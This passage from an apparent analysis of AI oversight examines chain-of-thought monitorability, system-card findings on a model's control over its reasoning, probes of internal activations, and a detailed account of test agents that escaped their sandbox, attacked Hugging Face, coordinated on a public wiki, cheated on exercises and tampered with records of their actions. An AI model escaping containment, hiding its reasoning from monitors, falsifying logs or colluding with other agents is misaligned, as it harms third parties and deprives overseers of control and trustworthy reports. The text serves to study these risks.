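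Practical obstacles limit how long a model can reason in loops. Each loop uses computing power that could have generated more tokens, so at some point writing becomes the better use of that power. Models also learn to reason partly from human writing, which contains many examples of people working through problems in words but none in vectors. According to Astral Codex Ten, nobody can yet train a model to reason in loops without limit. Better training methods could remove these obstacles.

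### Five conditions for a useful chain of thought

The five indicators in Davies and Bearman's audit correspond to five conditions, all of which have to hold if monitoring the chain of thought is to work:

1. The text exists, and the model needs it for complex reasoning.
2. People can read it.
3. It reflects the computation that produced the answer.
4. A monitor that reads it catches harmful behaviour.
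5. The monitor does better with the text than by watching actions alone.

Latent reasoning leaves no text to read. A model can also come to need written reasoning less without any change in its design. In June 2026, Redwood Research published a study which found that the length of task models can complete without a chain of thought had doubled roughly every year. With written reasoning, that length has doubled every few months, so models depend on writing more than ever for the hardest things they can do. This is only partly reassuring, because what they can do without writing is also growing, and some of it may be dangerous.

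Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the text can be hard to read. Astral Codex Ten mentions models that mix English with Chinese and others that develop their own jargon. When OpenAI published a report on misaligned agents, it printed "plain-language interpretations" beside the agents' original reasoning. Davies and Bearman suggest this was probably because readers would have struggled with the original. This failure is at least easy to notice. Davies and Bearman propose having another model score the text from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and checking that model against human ratings.

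It is much harder to tell whether readable text reflects what the network did. A model may settle on an answer immediately and then write a plausible argument for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens while the words themselves describe something else. Or it may encode its real reasoning in the choice and order of ordinary words, which researchers call steganography. Each possibility calls for a different test:

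- To look for invented justifications, researchers plant a hint that changes the answer and check whether the text mentions it.
- To find out whether the words matter, they alter the text and check whether performance suffers as they would expect.
- To look for a hidden code, they reword the text without changing its meaning. If the model then does worse, the exact wording was doing some of the work.

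A monitor may misjudge evidence even when it is in plain view. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a jury of three AI models to judge analyses of security flaws in software. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For the main model studied, it chose the right verdict (correct, partially correct or incorrect) 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have been right 53% of the time. Among analyses from three models, the jury recognised only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones as incorrect. Two human experts who saw the same material agreed with each other far more often than the jury agreed with either. Judging whether an analysis is right differs from catching a model that misbehaves, but both require a monitor to see through a plausible argument.

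How much a monitor gains from reading a model's reasoning also depends on the kind of harm. An agent's actions are enough to show that it deleted a company's files. But when a model does poorly on a safety test, a monitor that sees only its actions can't easily tell whether it tried and failed or held back on purpose. The gain from reading the reasoning can also shrink for a good reason, which is that monitors that see only actions have improved.

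### How training can hide bad reasoning

A developer that finds a model writing about cheating may want to punish it for doing so, but this can go wrong. Suppose that in reinforcement learning, an honest attempt at a task earns an average reward of 6, while cheating earns 10 because the automatic grader doesn't notice it. The developer then adds a penalty of 8 whenever the chain of thought mentions cheating.

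| What the model does | Reward before the penalty | Reward after it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Makes an honest attempt | 6 | 6 |
| Cheats and writes about it | 10 | 2 |
| Cheats without writing about it | 10 | 10 |

The penalty makes open cheating score lower than honesty, but silent cheating still scores highest. Training reinforces whatever scores higher, so if the model ever cheats silently, it will learn to do so more often. The developer would see fewer suspicious chains of thought and might conclude that the model had stopped cheating. Penalizing the cheating itself would avoid this, but it requires a grader that can detect cheating.

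The penalty could still work if the model could not cheat without writing down how. A deeper model can do more in one pass, so it can misbehave in more ways without writing anything down, and penalising the text is more likely to hide that misbehaviour.

A developer can create this pressure by accident. The same weights produce the reasoning and the final answer, so training a model to give more presentable answers may make its reasoning more presentable too. Korbak and colleagues warned in 2025 that readable reasoning may be fragile. As TNW points out, they also asked developers to report how monitorable their models are. OpenAI did so when it released GPT-6 Astra, and the results were poor.

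### What OpenAI found in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI gave Astra a range of tasks and used another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a monitor to answer questions about what Astra had done. In some tests, the researchers planted a hint and asked the monitor whether the hint had influenced Astra's answer. In others, they asked which steps Astra had taken, or whether it had cheated on a programming task. The score counts both the real cases a monitor catches and the innocent ones it clears, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

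OpenAI ran the same tests on Sol, the previous model, and compared the results:

| What the monitor could see | How Astra's score compared with Sol's |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths of text, with a smaller gap when the text was long |
| Actions and outputs only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths of text |

The last row matters most because OpenAI's monitors have access to everything when they check real use. Astra's actions reveal somewhat more than Sol's, but not enough to make up for what its chain of thought leaves out. Some of the improvement in the middle row also comes from flaws in the tests.

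Most of the decline occurs because Astra writes less. Its chains of thought are shorter, often omit the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. When Astra does write at length, the decline mostly disappears, though two of the tests still showed it. In those tests, information that OpenAI had planted changed Astra's answers, but the chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to it. This looks like the invented justification that Davies and Bearman warn about.

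OpenAI also switched off Astra's chain of thought and found that it could still do a "greatly expanded" range of tasks compared with earlier models. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can do without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. At the rate Redwood Research found, that increase would take more than three years. The institute's estimate is tentative and the two may not be comparable, but together they suggest a jump above the earlier trend.

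Astra is also much better than two older models, Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking, at controlling what it writes while it reasons. OpenAI tested this with harmless instructions about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything else. The two older models wrote about William Clark, Ronald Reagan's interior secretary. Astra wrote about sunlight crossing a wooden desk and still gave the right answer.

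If a model can control its chain of thought, there is one less reason to trust that text. The model won't necessarily use this ability to deceive anyone, since it would have to do so on purpose and still complete its task. When testers told Astra to get past monitors, it sometimes succeeded, more often than Sol did. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger may be mostly limited to tasks simple enough for a model to do without writing out its reasoning.

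### Better behaved, according to a monitor

OpenAI released the model anyway because its results on alignment tests had improved. In one of these tests, OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its staff's past work and had Astra and Sol each carry out the next step in a simulation. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra 34 times and by Sol 73 times. "Serious" means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

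These figures include only the misbehaviour that a monitor noticed, and Astra is harder to monitor. Assuming every flag was correct, there would be no improvement if the monitor was only 47% as likely to catch Astra's serious misbehaviour as Sol's. A drop that large seems unlikely, because OpenAI found that monitors can recognise many highly destructive actions without reading the model's reasoning. If the drop was smaller, Astra is still better behaved than Sol, but by less than the measured difference.

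The chain of thought also showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of Sol's. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol when every case in which either model showed such awareness was excluded. But this correction also relies on the chain of thought. A model that writes less may recognise a test without recording it, so the true rate of awareness could be higher. Less readable reasoning therefore weakens the evidence for good behaviour and makes bad behaviour harder to find.

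Outside tests had mixed results. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. But Astra wrote about being in a test in at least 41% of samples, and Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way. The AI Security Institute ran simulated cybersecurity exercises in which the instructions didn't specify whether the internet was off limits. Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to go wrong, Astra always discussed the task's limits in its chain of thought but still often exceeded them. Readable reasoning helps prevent harm only if someone reads it and can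 step in.

OpenAI doesn't know why Astra has more control over its chain of thought. It is fairly confident that it didn't put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought during training, and quite confident that changes to the model's architecture are not the reason. It found that this control increases during reinforcement learning and correlates with the ability to work without writing out its reasoning. If both come from greater capability, other developers should see them increase as their own models improve.

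### Google's and Anthropic's findings

Davies and Bearman collected reports from the other two leading developers. Google DeepMind described monitoring its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as "more challenging compared to past models". It still considered the model's chain of thought legible and informative, and found no spontaneous attempts to disguise the reasoning. Adjusted for text length, Argon's control over its chain of thought was no greater than Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

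Anthropic raised concerns similar to OpenAI's, particularly about its most powerful models, the Mythos class. It reported that, with the prompt that worked best, Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its chain of thought than Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's tests also consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, meaning text that doesn't match how the model reached its answer, but its more powerful models have been doing better on this.

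All three developers see monitoring getting harder, but only OpenAI reports a large drop. The size of the difference is uncertain because the companies define and measure these properties differently. Still, Argon's result is some evidence that a more capable model doesn't have to gain as much control over its chain of thought as Astra did.

### Reading the numbers instead of the words

If text becomes less useful, monitors might read the network's internal numbers instead. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with the small model mentioned above. They added a hint to each question suggesting the correct answer, such as "I think the answer is 1020". They counted the model as relying on the hint if it gave a different answer without the hint and the suggested answer with it. Before the test, they trained the models further so that all of them would sometimes rely on the hints. Each monitor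 then had to classify whether the hint had changed the answer, using only the run that included the hint.

In mathematics, written reasoning helped show when a model had copied its answer from a hint, because the answer often contradicted the working. The model's last calculation disagreed with its answer in 79% of the cases where it had relied on the hint and in only 4% of the others. The written reasoning was much less useful on common-sense questions, where a model can find a plausible reason for almost any answer.

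The most consistent monitor was a *probe*, a small program trained to recognise a behaviour from the network's internal numbers. It worked on both written and latent reasoning. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that latent reasoning isn't necessarily harder to monitor, and that the type of task and the monitor's access to the network matter more.

The probe did worse on unfamiliar questions. The researchers scored how well it separated the two kinds of case, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfection. On a different set of common-sense questions, its score for written reasoning fell by 0.05, to 0.76. Its score fell by 0.17, to 0.74, for one kind of latent reasoning and by 0.25, to 0.53, for the other, which is hardly better than guessing. This matters because a safety monitor has to recognise misbehaviour in situations that nobody prepared it for.

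The model in this study has about a billion weights, which is tiny by frontier standards, and copying a hint is far simpler than planning sabotage. Ferreira and colleagues did not test recurrent depth, or whether a model under pressure in training could learn to fool a probe, as other research suggests it could. The study gives some reason to hope that reasoning can remain detectable without text, but it doesn't show that this would be true for a model like Astra.

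A probe also requires access to the network's internal numbers, which developers rarely give to outsiders. An outside evaluator can read a chain of thought without special tools. If monitoring came to depend on probes, developers would have even more control over who can check their models.

### How much to blame recurrent depth

The Information reported that the technique behind the September dispute was recurrent depth. OpenAI has not fully confirmed this, though Pachocki did not deny it. In November, Davies and Bearman still treated it as an unconfirmed media report.

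Greenblatt wrote that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", Hashim reports. He mainly feared that developers would extend the technique until models did all or nearly all of their reasoning out of sight, according to Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish article that relays a TechCrunch report. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase the number of loops and make the chain of thought impossible to monitor. The same article says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had reportedly discussed the technique too.

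Pachocki replied that Astra's depth "is within a factor of two of GPT-4", a model from 2023. Suppose that GPT-4 has 120 layers, which is a guess because OpenAI has never published the number, and that a harmful plan takes 1,000 steps in a row. GPT-4 would need at least nine passes, with eight written notes between them. A model twice as deep would need at least five passes, with four notes. A monitor would have fewer chances to notice the plan, but the model would still have to write some notes. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is far from the fully hidden reasoning that Greenblatt fears.

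*What is neuralese?* points out a weakness in this reply, which is that outsiders have no direct evidence for the figure. The article also asks whether the depth is a real limit or just a setting that OpenAI could change. A developer that wants more layers has to build and train a larger network, but it might be able to add loops to a network it already has. So even if two models of equal depth are equally easy to monitor today, the looped one could be more likely to become harder to monitor later.

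Some critics objected to any step in this direction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told his followers that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. A ban on loops is easier to defend against competitive pressure than a limit on depth, because a company can always argue for a slightly higher limit. But developers could still build deeper networks without loops, which have the same effect on how much a model can do in one pass.

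Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder even without changes in design. OpenAI's results partly support this, since the company doesn't think architecture caused Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. But recurrent depth may still have contributed to Astra's ability to work without writing out its reasoning, which it would be expected to improve. *Astra is hard to monitor* accepts that Astra uses only a little recurrent depth and that OpenAI believes the damage so far is minimal, but it warns of a race to the bottom and supports using rules to prevent one if necessary.

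TechRadar's *Why is there so much worry about OpenAI Astra* quotes Pachocki at the launch on what OpenAI would do if monitoring degraded "beyond a certain level": "We will withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence." OpenAI said it would explain its approach in the coming months. Until it names the level, nobody else can tell whether Astra is close to it, and a company under pressure could choose a level that its next model wouldn't exceed.

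### Whether the text was ever a faithful record

Greenblatt and Pachocki both think the chain of thought is worth protecting. A more sceptical view is that developers should never have relied on it, because it has always left out some of what determines a model's answers. If so, losing it might do less harm than either of them supposes, and might even reduce false confidence.

Li and colleagues offer some support for part of this view. They distinguish four properties: whether people can see the reasoning, whether it matches the network's computation, whether researchers can locate the mechanism behind a behaviour, and whether a monitor can detect that behaviour. Evidence for one doesn't establish the others. In one of their studies, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint that appealed to authority, but seven analyses of the network failed to isolate a compact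 mechanism for the change. The monitor's success did not show that the reasoning was useful either, because a simple rule based only on the final answer did equally well.

A monitor can catch misbehaviour by reading an incomplete or partly inaccurate chain of thought, as long as the text contains enough clues. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that could see only actions, even though the text did not fully reflect the model's reasoning. Developers who treated the text as a transcript of that reasoning were mistaken, but they would still lose a useful way to catch misbehaviour if it became harder to read.

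### What outsiders can check

Nearly all the evidence about Astra, Argon and the Mythos models comes from the companies that built them. In their audit, Davies and Bearman gave all three developers full marks for reporting uplift, but only partial marks for the other four indicators. Readers can follow one company's models over time to some extent, but can't reliably compare them with a rival's because the companies' tests differ.

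Outside evaluators sometimes get better access. During a pilot assessment in early 2026, METR read the raw chains of thought of several developers' internal models under agreed terms. Apollo's access to Astra was much more limited. It had three days and could see the chain of thought on two of them. It had never had such access to Sol, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of tests with that of an older model, GPT-5.5, which left a gap in the record where OpenAI reported its largest decline.

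Information about architecture is even harder to obtain. Even a full chain of thought doesn't show an outsider how many loops the network ran between one word and the next. Anthropic has said it would generally try to share such details with evaluators when they are highly relevant to a risk assessment. It also warned of "a high risk of inadvertent leaks", since competitors would want to copy a design that makes models cheaper to run.

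## How late detection turns an error into lasting harm

Reasoning that is hard to read is dangerous only when it delays the discovery of a mistake until nobody can undo it. How much this matters depends on how much time people have to find the mistake and what they need to see to find it.

### Four tasks that need visibility

Before a developer releases a model, testers can take their time looking for dangerous behaviour and run the same task thousands of times. But they see the model only in situations they thought of, and a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in real use.

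Once the model is in use, a monitor has to detect harm as it happens. The situations are now real, but the monitor can usually check each one only once, and a correct alarm may be useless if it comes a week late.

After misbehaviour is detected, investigators have to find its cause. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants them to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether it emerged suddenly. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. In the meantime, the developer must either keep the system switched off or run it without knowing what went wrong.

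The last task is to confirm that a repair worked, and harder-to-read reasoning may impair this task most. Davies and Bearman warn that a model punished for suspicious text may keep cheating but stop writing about it, so a clean record is weak evidence that the repair worked. A developer that wrongly believes its repair worked is worse off than one that knows it still has a problem, because it returns to normal operation.

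### Discovery against the clock

Suppose an AI system has begun doing something harmful. Each day there is a chance *d* that someone able to stop it finds out, and after *K* days the harm becomes permanent. If each day's chance is independent of the others, the harm becomes permanent with probability

*(1 − d)^K*

| Chance of detection per day | Permanent after 3 days | After 10 days | After 30 days |
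|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 34% | 3% | Under 0.1% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 21% |

If people have ten days to detect an error before its harm becomes permanent, a fall in the daily chance of detection from 30% to 5% raises the risk of permanent harm from about 3% to about 60%. This sixfold drop in the daily chance of detection makes permanent harm about 21 times as likely. At 5% a day, people would need about 70 days to bring the risk back down to 3%.

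Better monitoring helps most when damage takes a moderate amount of time to become permanent. If it becomes permanent within seconds, hardly any monitor can stop it, and only a barrier that prevents the action will work. If it takes years, even a poor monitor will probably detect the error.

The formula is too optimistic in two ways. It leaves out the time people need to stop the system after discovering the harm. If that takes three days, they have only seven to notice the harm, and the two risks rise from 3% and 60% to 8% and 70%. The formula also assumes that a monitor that missed the harm yesterday is just as likely to catch it today, but the monitor may be unable to detect that kind of harm. For example, a monitor might be able to detect only half of all kinds of misbehaviour, with a 60% chance of catching those each day. Its average chance on the first day is 30%, which the formula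 turns into a 3% risk of permanent harm after ten days, but the actual risk is 50%.

A second observer can make up for such a blind spot. If the developer has a 5% chance of noticing the error each day and an outsider has an independent 20% chance, adding the outsider cuts the chance that the error is still unnoticed after ten days from 60% to 6%.

### When poor visibility is a reason to wait

In the earlier two-period example (a one-in-ten chance of danger, a gain of 10 per period if the system is safe and a loss of 80 if it is not), people learned either the whole truth or nothing. Now let *q* be the chance that they notice the danger during the first period of use and withdraw the system. Deploying now is worth

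*0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × [80 + 80 × (1 − q)] = 2 + 8q*

Alternatively, the developer waits one period and runs tests. If the system is dangerous, the tests reveal it with probability *t*, and they never condemn a safe system. Waiting is worth

*0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 80 × (1 − t) = 1 + 8t*

Waiting is therefore better only if *t* is at least an eighth, or 12.5 percentage points, higher than *q*. Here are some invented cases:

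| How readable the system is | *q* | *t* | Deploy now | Wait and test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy to read | 0.8 | 0.8 | 8.4 | 7.4 |
| Hard to read in use and in tests | 0.4 | 0.4 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| Hard to read only in use | 0.4 | 0.8 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| Hard to read only in tests | 0.8 | 0.4 | 8.4 | 4.2 |

If opacity harms testing and detection in use equally, both options lose value, but deploying at once is still better. Opacity favours waiting if it mainly harms detection in use, or if the developer can use the time to make the system readable again. In the second row, raising *t* from 0.4 to 0.8 this way would make waiting worth 7.4, compared with 5.2 for deploying at once.

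These results depend on the chance of danger. If it were 15% and *q* were 0.4, deploying at once would have an expected value of −2.2, which is worse for the developer than never deploying.

The daily model gives a value for *q*. If the first period lasts ten days and the chance of detection is 30% a day, *q* is 0.97 and deploying now is worth 9.8, while waiting is worth at most 9, even with perfect tests. If the chance of detection is 5% a day, *q* falls to 0.40, and waiting is better when tests would reveal the danger more than 53% of the time.

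It isn't obvious which row of the table fits a model like GPT-6 Astra. Its shorter chains of thought give both live monitors and testers less to read. Testers can partly compensate by repeating a task many times, which a live monitor can't do. That would be some reason to wait, though nobody has measured *q* or *t* for a real model.

The example also assumes that testing is safe. In July 2026, OpenAI's tests themselves caused harm.

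### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity exercises, to test its models. Most of the agents involved in the incident ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and a few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet. It had also switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities.

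OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives most of these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left the first message for other agents on a shared software server | |
| 26 May | Some used that server to reach the internet without permission | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the messages and forbidden internet access |
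| 27 June | Some probed OpenAI's research network | On-call staff traced an alert to the tests and advised that stopping them was not required |
| 5 July | Heavy activity had brought the server down the night before | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server and took it offline |
| 7–8 July | Some reached the internet again | OpenAI had rebuilt the server and resumed the tests |
| 11–13 July | Hundreds attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on the 13th |
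| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in |
| 19 July | Some took over more of OpenAI's own systems | An alert started a new investigation |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, then said so publicly |

OpenAI learned of its part in the attack nine days after the attack began, and about 55 days after one of its teams first saw an agent get around the internet restrictions. Several people had seen signs of trouble, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting incidents did not understand in early July what the agents' messages to one another meant. OpenAI had also focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on internal coding work and paid less attention to research runs like these, so the delay was not caused by unreadable reasoning.

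Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did, partly because it used AI to sort through its security alerts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it ran on its own computers.

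By 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken in, but not which model the system used. OpenAI was unaware that its agents had attacked another company, though it knew they had taken over one of its own servers. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI discovered the connection three days later, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them.

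OpenAI's rebuilt server shows how a repair can appear to work before it fails. Staff closed the routes they knew about and restricted what agents could request. Three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July, but another succeeded about a day and a half later. The early failures were evidence that the old routes were closed, but OpenAI couldn't tell from them whether the agents would look for new ones. It had fixed flaws in the software, but it had trained the research model while agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet through the earlier server. Its later review found that training had rewarded similar behaviour.

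### Messages on a public website

Other discoveries took longer. Between May and July, OpenAI's agents also used DseWiki, a largely dormant German wiki for programmers, to exchange messages in which they shared test answers and ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Their first successful edit was on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages over six weeks under 3,700 names, while other counts of the messages range from just over 15,000 to nearly 20,000.

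The agents' messages were in plain language on a public page. A moderator noticed them in June and began deleting pages, but the agents made backups, and the moderator couldn't switch the agents off. Reuters reported on 4 September, 103 days after the first successful edit, that outside researchers had found the messages in late August (Seetharaman and Satter, *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*).

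It is unclear when OpenAI found out. Seetharaman and Satter's unnamed sources said officials had learned of it weeks earlier and kept it quiet. The outside researchers suspected OpenAI had known for longer. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. Most of the 103 days reflect a failure to tell others if OpenAI stopped the agents then, or a failure to notice if it learned only in August. OpenAI did not give a date, but denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation and said the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents.

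Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 sites besides the wiki that agents had used between May and July, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites*. Yoon thought it almost certain that others remained unknown.

In June, OpenAI's agents also accessed a portal of Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people. The company learned of this in August, and the public heard about it in September.

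If the daily chance of detection, *d*, is constant, discovery takes 1/*d* days on average. OpenAI's nine-day delay in the Hugging Face case would then imply a daily chance of about 11%, and a delay of 60 days, roughly that of the Medicare case, would imply less than 2%. If harm became permanent after ten days, the chance of not detecting the error in time would be about 31% in the first case and 85% in the second. These figures are very rough because each estimates *d* from a single delay. They probably also overstate the chance of detection, because known incidents exclude errors nobody has found.

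### What readable reasoning revealed

After the Hugging Face attack, two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They obtained the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts containing raw chains of thought. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

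The transcripts also contained evidence of the agents' motives that could not be found in their actions. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would have passed the test. But they incorrectly believed that an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grader worked, not to steal answers. OpenAI's report gives more weight to the search for answers. The motive matters for the fix, because better protection for the answers would not remove a reason to investigate the grader.

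METR could also see that agents had recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway, partly to help the other agents. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents succeeded on a small scale, making it look as though they had run a different command from the one they ran. A monitor that relied only on the recorded actions could have been misled about those steps. The agents did not seem interested in disguising their chains of thought, perhaps because they did not expect the grader to read them. A model that expected its chain of thought to be read might write something different.

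OpenAI also used readable reasoning to look for causes in training. It reviewed past chains of thought and found that cheating had increased over the training runs that led to the research model. It also found that 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board, which suggests that seemingly impossible problems pushed agents towards cheating.

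### What the investigators could not check

OpenAI set the dates for METR's investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. The investigation did not cover the earlier misbehaviour in training, the later takeover of OpenAI's systems, the causes in training, the safeguards or OpenAI's planned repairs. Of the four tasks that need visibility, the investigators could help with part of the third and none of the fourth.

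They couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away after the incident, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI gave them more transcripts when they pointed out gaps, and METR says the report notes any removal of material important to their conclusions. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that evaluators who depend on a company for access have a reason to stay on good terms with it. METR acknowledges that such considerations influenced its judgement while drafting, but it stands by its findings.

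Even the readable part was too long for people to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, reading them would have taken one person more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators relied instead on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and describing malicious behaviour too kindly, and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. Such investigations would be much harder without readable reasoning, though people might not understand what happened even with it.

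US Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) raised this problem in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September. He was concerned that technical changes in Astra could make a similar future incident harder to investigate. He asked OpenAI to provide, by 24 September, a list of every case in which its agents had escaped containment, an explanation of how it had missed thousands of public messages, and the reasons for limiting METR's data. The letter also described Astra as "more prone to attempting to evade monitoring", which goes further than the system card's finding that Astra was better at evading monitoring when told to do so.

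### Whether monitoring would have helped

OpenAI says that the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced "would have caught the initial relevant activity" more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about cheating. In preliminary tests that OpenAI ran on transcripts from the incident, a separate system that reviews agents' actions before they take effect flagged most of the dangerous ones.

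OpenAI made both claims after it knew what to look for, and METR's investigation did not cover them. A warning would also have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they let the tests continue after receiving a correct alert on 27 June. When a serious alert arrives, OpenAI's new procedure requires staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

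Detecting an intrusion within minutes matters because the agents worked quickly. Less than 13 hours after first running code on one of Hugging Face's machines, they had administrative access to several groups of machines. If the chance of detection is 30% per day, there is an 82% chance that nobody notices within 13 hours. Reducing that to 3% would require a detection chance of about 24% per hour. Automated monitors might achieve this, but people reading logs almost certainly couldn't.

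OpenAI published its plan to expand chain-of-thought monitoring on 26 August. Eight days later it began releasing Astra, whose chain of thought gives a monitor less information than its predecessor's did.

### The harms were contained

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into a company, the company noticed, OpenAI found the cause, and no lasting disaster followed. One could reasonably take comfort from this. If most failures go this way, people can correct their mistakes as they go, and opacity may be a serious nuisance but not a threat.

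People repaired most of the known damage. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or datasets that others download. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the systems they had taken over.

The loss of confidentiality was harder to repair. Agents downloaded four private code repositories and copied private data, some of which they put on public pages. Even after those copies are deleted, someone else may still have one. The loss is tolerable at this scale, but the same uncertainty would remain if agents had copied medical records or the weights of a dangerous model.

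Containment also depended partly on luck. Many agents stopped at about the same time early on 12 July, including every central coordinator of the attack that METR identified, and METR doesn't know why. The remaining agents had found little about the grader, and activity fell before Hugging Face cut them off. Agents that could have used Hugging Face's data to pursue their goal might have kept going.

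Some keys and code from the attack remained after it was stopped. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found these and used them to regain control of OpenAI's server. OpenAI reported that the research model and its relatives had been shut down by 23 July, but six days later it found one more version. It had missed this version even though it was searching its own computers and no rival or thief was hiding the copy.

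A record of contained incidents is weak evidence that the next one will be contained. Suppose five similar incidents have passed without lasting harm. If the chance of lasting harm were 45% each time, five good outcomes in a row would still happen about one time in 20. Five such outcomes can therefore rule out only very high risks, even if future systems are no more capable than past ones.

More capable systems could act faster, leaving fewer days before harm becomes permanent. They could also do more without writing it down, lowering the chance of detection each day. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one.

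Her warning is a forecast, and defenders will have better AI too, as Hugging Face did. But the 2026 incidents show that a developer can receive several warnings and still respond too late to prevent an attack, even when its agents write down what they intend to do.

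## What delay costs, and when it raises the risk

Building AI systems more slowly would give people more time to respond to warnings, but delay can cause permanent losses too. If AI would lead to a cure for some cancer in 2035 and a slower pace moves it to 2036, people whom the cure would have saved will die in between. The argument about option value rests on the assumption that people who wait can still enjoy the benefits later, which is false for these people.

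### How much risk growth is worth

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculated what chance of human extinction a society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The journal *American Economic Review: Insights* published the final version in 2024. In the simpler of its two models, AI makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it brings a probability δ of killing everyone. Society should keep using it until

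*value of a year of life = growth rate / δ*

The value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for an average American, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a year's consumption is about $40,000. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and extra money matters less to them. If δ is 1%, the right-hand side is 10, so society should use AI until the value of a year of life has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on the utility function, which gives the wellbeing *u* that a person gets from consumption *c*:

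*u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)*

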